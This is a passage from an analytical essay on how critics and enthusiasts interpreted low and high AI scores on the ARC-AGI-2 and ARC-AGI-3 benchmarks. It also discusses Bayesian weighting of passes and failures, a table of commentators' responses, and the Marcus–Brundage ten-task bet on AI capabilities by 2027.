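ARC Prize picks tasks that are "relatively easy for humans, yet hard, or impossible, for AI", according to Greg Kamradt's launch statement for ARC-AGI-2, which Willison quoted. A low opening score was therefore likely on any view of what language models can eventually do. If a low score had a 98% chance under claim 2 and a 93% chance under its rival, seeing one would raise a reader's confidence in claim 2 from 50% to 51%.

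ARC Prize selects which tests to launch as well as which tasks to include in them. It was very unlikely to launch a successor that existing models already passed, so the public was very unlikely to see a high opening score.

The designers had looked for tasks that people can do and AI cannot, and the low scores showed that they had found many. By François Chollet's criterion for AGI, each successful search counts against the claim that AGI already exists. The scores don't show how long the tasks will stay hard.

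The speed of later progress is more informative because the designers could not choose it. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 did well on it, while ARC-AGI-2 lasted about eleven months and ARC-AGI-3 under six. This pattern is much easier to explain if models were getting better at unfamiliar problems than if they were not improving.

It is still an imperfect measure, because some of the shortening may reflect greater effort. Prize money and publicity grew over those years, and companies began to report ARC scores at their launches, so each new test attracted more effort than the last. Chollet had said that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise quickly if companies targeted it.

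### Necessary but not sufficient

The best defence of treating failures and successes differently is that passing a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. Someone who believes this can treat a failure as decisive and a success as minor without contradiction.

A failure can justify a larger change in a reader's estimate than a pass does. Suppose a reader gives a new system a 5% chance of being AGI, and assumes that an AGI would certainly pass the test and a lesser system would pass half the time. A failure lowers the 5% to zero, while a pass raises it only to about 10%. The effect of a pass depends heavily on how often lesser systems would pass. If they would pass only one time in ten, a pass raises the 5% to about 34%. Anyone who defends unequal weighting this way therefore needs to have said beforehand how likely a system short of AGI was to pass.

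Chollet gave failure on ARC-AGI-1 more weight than success. On January 6, 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that failing the test means "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". He wrote that passing it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals "rather little" about how intelligent a system is or how close it comes to people.

Chollet wrote this two and a half weeks after o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1, so for that test it was partly an interpretation after the fact. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accused him of shifting the goalposts, citing his 2019 statement that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and the 2024 prize announcement, which placed a solution on the critical path to AGI. Bouchard replied that the second statement was Mike Knoop's and that both were consistent with Chollet's post. She was right that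 they do not contradict it, since a step on the path to AGI need not be AGI itself. Even so, the emphasis had moved from how much the test could measure to its limits.

For ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, however, Bouchard and ARC Prize gave the warning before the results, so they did not invent it to dismiss a high score. Bouchard wrote in April 2025 that no result on ARC-AGI-2, "even a score of 100%", would show that a system is AGI. She said models short of AGI should be able to solve the test with some innovation, and she hoped this would happen within a few years. ARC Prize likewise said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

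This protects claim 3, that human-level general AI is not near, reasonably well. If Bouchard expected lesser systems to pass before long, a pass should raise her estimate only modestly. It should still raise it, because the models' weakness on ARC was the first reason she listed for expecting no AGI by 2030. Her other reasons, such as AI's small measured effect on productivity and the longer timelines in expert surveys, may be good ones, but after a pass her forecast depends more on them.

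The same defence barely supports claim 2. If failing ARC means that a system can hardly adapt to unfamiliar situations, passing means that it can adapt to some. Chollet draws this conclusion in a post that Bouchard quoted in April 2025 to explain why ARC-AGI-2 mattered. A skeptic who accepts this reasoning can still say that a high score is far from AGI. But to keep the strong form of claim 2, they need to show that the success was not real adaptation. That means returning to the contamination argument, which also weakens the earlier failures as evidence.

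Gary Marcus's claim is somewhat easier to defend because it is a matter of degree. He says networks do better near their training data than far from it. One high score cannot refute that, but the low scores were not strong evidence for it either, unless someone could say how far the puzzles were from what the models had seen.

### What the main voices said at each stage

The table shows how the most prominent commentators responded to each of the four events. Claim 1 is that scaling up pretraining alone will not produce generalization, and claim 4 is that progress needs explicit symbolic components. "None known" means no known public comment on that result.

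| Voice | ARC-AGI-2 low | ARC-AGI-2 high | ARC-AGI-3 low | ARC-AGI-3 high | Claims concerned | Change of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Little use in spring 2025; in August cited GPT-5's score against it | None known | None known | "Great and impressive"; vindicates symbolic models; not proof of AGI | 1 and 2 in 2025; 3 and 4 in 2026 | None stated |
| Yarrow Bouchard | "Clear evidence" of much less than human generality | Asked whether companies had trained for the test | Recommended the leaderboard | None known | 2 and 3 | Less trust in benchmarks; none stated on AGI |
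| Melanie Mitchell | None known | Right answers may come from unintended rules | None known | None known | 2 | None; has asked for controlled tests since 2024 |
| ARC Prize | AGI needs new ideas | Models "excel at reasoning", with some overfitting | AI cannot yet explore and adapt as people do | Astra "clears this bar"; not AGI | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes, on action efficiency; Chollet also on pace |
| Lukas Donkers | None known | None known | Only "a completely new paradigm" will master it | None known | 2 | None known |
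| Jensen Huang | None known | None known | Reportedly thought AGI already existed | AGI has arrived | Rejects 3 | None |

Nearly half of the result cells are marked "None known". This silence distorts the debate, though it is not a double standard and nobody is obliged to comment publicly on every leaderboard. If critics mostly speak after failures and enthusiasts after successes, readers get a lopsided account even when each speaker is consistent.

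ARC Prize has the most complete record and probably the most even-handed. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) described the gap as one between following instructions and being able to "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations". The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators took the scores below 1% to show how far AI was from human-like adaptability. When Astra closed the gap, ARC Prize credited it with the ability that the low scores were meant to show AI lacked. ARC Prize also admitted that it had been wrong to expect AI to need many more moves than people. Its belief that AGI needs new ideas is harder to assess, because ARC Prize has kept it through both low and high scores.

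Mitchell also applies the same standard to high and low headline scores. She asked for variants and controls when o3 succeeded in 2024, and her group later ran them. Some of her own results favour the models.

Bouchard treated failures and successes less evenly. In May 2025, when the test was five weeks old, she called the low scores conclusive against the claim that o3 was AGI and also took them as a sign of slow progress. She had already raised a worry about special training by then. It didn't undermine her conclusion about o3, but it should have made her less confident that progress was slow, since that conclusion depended on the test remaining useful. When the top score later reached 54%, she turned to whether the scores meant anything.

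Marcus's reading of the scores raises a different problem. In August 2025 he used GPT-5's weak score on ARC-AGI-2 as part of a case for giving neurosymbolic AI a chance. In September 2026 he treated Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as a vindication of symbolic world models. A result and its opposite cannot both raise the probability of the same hypothesis, so if low and high scores both count in favor of symbolic methods, the scores are not evidence about claim 4.

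He would probably answer that the evidence is how Astra played, not how well it scored. That is fair, because the symbolic notes are a separate observation from the score. But it also means that if a later model does as well without writing or using anything like a symbolic model, that should count against claim 4.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) took a similar view of a later success. He called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it had needed an exceptional mathematician's guidance, a symbolic proof checker (Lean), and a large library of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in most fields. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much else.

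Marcus can point to his 2024 prediction that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. The comparison with chess is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes code and plays the ARC games. His practical point is that the proof may still be weak evidence about work on contracts or tax returns.

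To stay honest, Aaronson imagines sending recent news back twenty years and asks what he would have concluded then. This guards against forgetting how surprising something once was, but it relies on reconstructing an old opinion from memory. Nobody needs to do that with ARC, because Donkers said in the spring of 2026 that a big company could not solve ARC-AGI-2 with money and computing power. By September, a large company's model had nearly perfect scores. Unless Astra turns out to contain something he would call a new paradigm, his prediction was wrong.

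### The same check for enthusiasts

Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake, dismissing a low score as the product of a rigged test and treating a high one as a sign of AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined the statements by Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman after Astra's release. Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The paper found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

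Without a threshold, no score could have counted against them. Huang is the clearer case. According to the interviewer who spoke to Kamradt in the spring, Huang already thought AGI had arrived, at a time when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the September score can't have persuaded him. The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only formalized and verified it.

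The selection effect also weakens the enthusiasts' case. If the opening score was low partly because designers targeted the weak spots of existing models, some of the later rise comes from new models having different weak spots. The Algorithmic Bridge marvelled in November 2025 that it had taken years of progress to go from 0% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2 before Google's model reached 45%. But many of those years produced models that predated the test and that it was designed to defeat, so the contrast overstates how suddenly ability improved. The selection effect cannot, however, explain scores of 95%, which are far above the average person's.

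Enthusiasts also should not compare a failure under one harness with a success under another, as many reports did when they set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The same rule applies to critics such as Constantin who prefer Astra's 62.7%.

Enthusiasts' forecasts have often failed as well. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, writes that in April 2024 Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no reply. An enthusiast who sets a later date after a miss, without saying what the miss showed, is doing much the same thing as a skeptic who names a new test.

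But a missed deadline can hide progress, just as Bouchard's correct forecast about the 60% line did. Aidan McLau estimated a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) The review *2025 in AI predictions* correctly grades the estimate as false, though a 60% forecast should fail fairly often. OpenAI published its solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, a little over eight months after the deadline, so someone who expected such a result to take decades was much further off than McLau.

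### The ten-task bet

Forecasts with agreed terms are harder to reinterpret later. On December 30, 2024, ten days after OpenAI announced o3, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The tasks, shortened here, are:

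1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do much the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert user.
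7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again on that condition.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet looks favourable to Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. But the odds are a weaker sign of confidence than they look, because each man pledged to give away his own sum whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. They also warned readers not to infer from the odds that Marcus lacked confidence.

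A panel of judges acceptable to both parties will decide whether the tasks are technically feasible at modest cost. The terms suggest about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges are not supposed to mark a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The bet's structure favours him because AI can miss only two tasks, so even if it does everything else, it must still manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks.

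The bet is therefore almost the opposite of an ARC test. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But few people could do eight of these things, so if AI falls short and Marcus wins, that would be little evidence that AI lacks the generality of an ordinary person.

The count so far supports Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On September 2, 2026, he put the number solved at "approximately zero". The next day, in the post that praised Astra, he wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them.

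Zero is probably too strict under the bet's own terms. Task 4 closely resembles ARC-AGI-3, where Astra learned and won nearly all the hidden games, at a cost of about $19,000 for the whole set. Astra has not met the task's condition, because "almost any new video game" covers far more than ARC's games, which are small, turn-based and free of language. But the result bears directly on whether the task is feasible, and Marcus did not connect the result to the task in his post, beyond hoping to see Astra tried on the list.

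Task 10 also looks closer to being met than a zero suggests. The system must correctly convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, whose proofs rely only on results that existing formal libraries contain or nearly contain. This clarification to the bet's terms came out of a discussion between Ernest Davis, who first framed the task, and Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about it. Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is a single case, but a hard one. For task 9, supporters of Brundage could cite the recent proofs. Marcus could point out that the terms allow little or no human involvement, and that people supplied key ideas for the Navier–Stokes result and guided the Riemann proof for months.

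The writer Benjamin Todd has accused Marcus of moving to new examples of AI failure once models succeed at the old ones. Marcus's use of ARC-AGI-2 gives this some support. He cited the test when GPT-5 did badly on it, and is not known to have returned to it when later models did well. By November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) was basing his case on costs, elusive profits and unreliability rather than puzzle tests.

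Someone who thinks models fail on unfamiliar problems should look for new examples, since the old ones are no longer unfamiliar. They would be at fault only if they ignored the old problems once models solved them. The financial argument is also not a new fallback, since Marcus first made it in August 2023.

Todd's charge applies least to the bet between Marcus and Brundage. In 2024 they set the ten tasks, a deadline, and the number of tasks that would count as success. The AGI Society reports that Marcus referred to the same ten tasks when he answered Huang's claim about AGI in September 2026.
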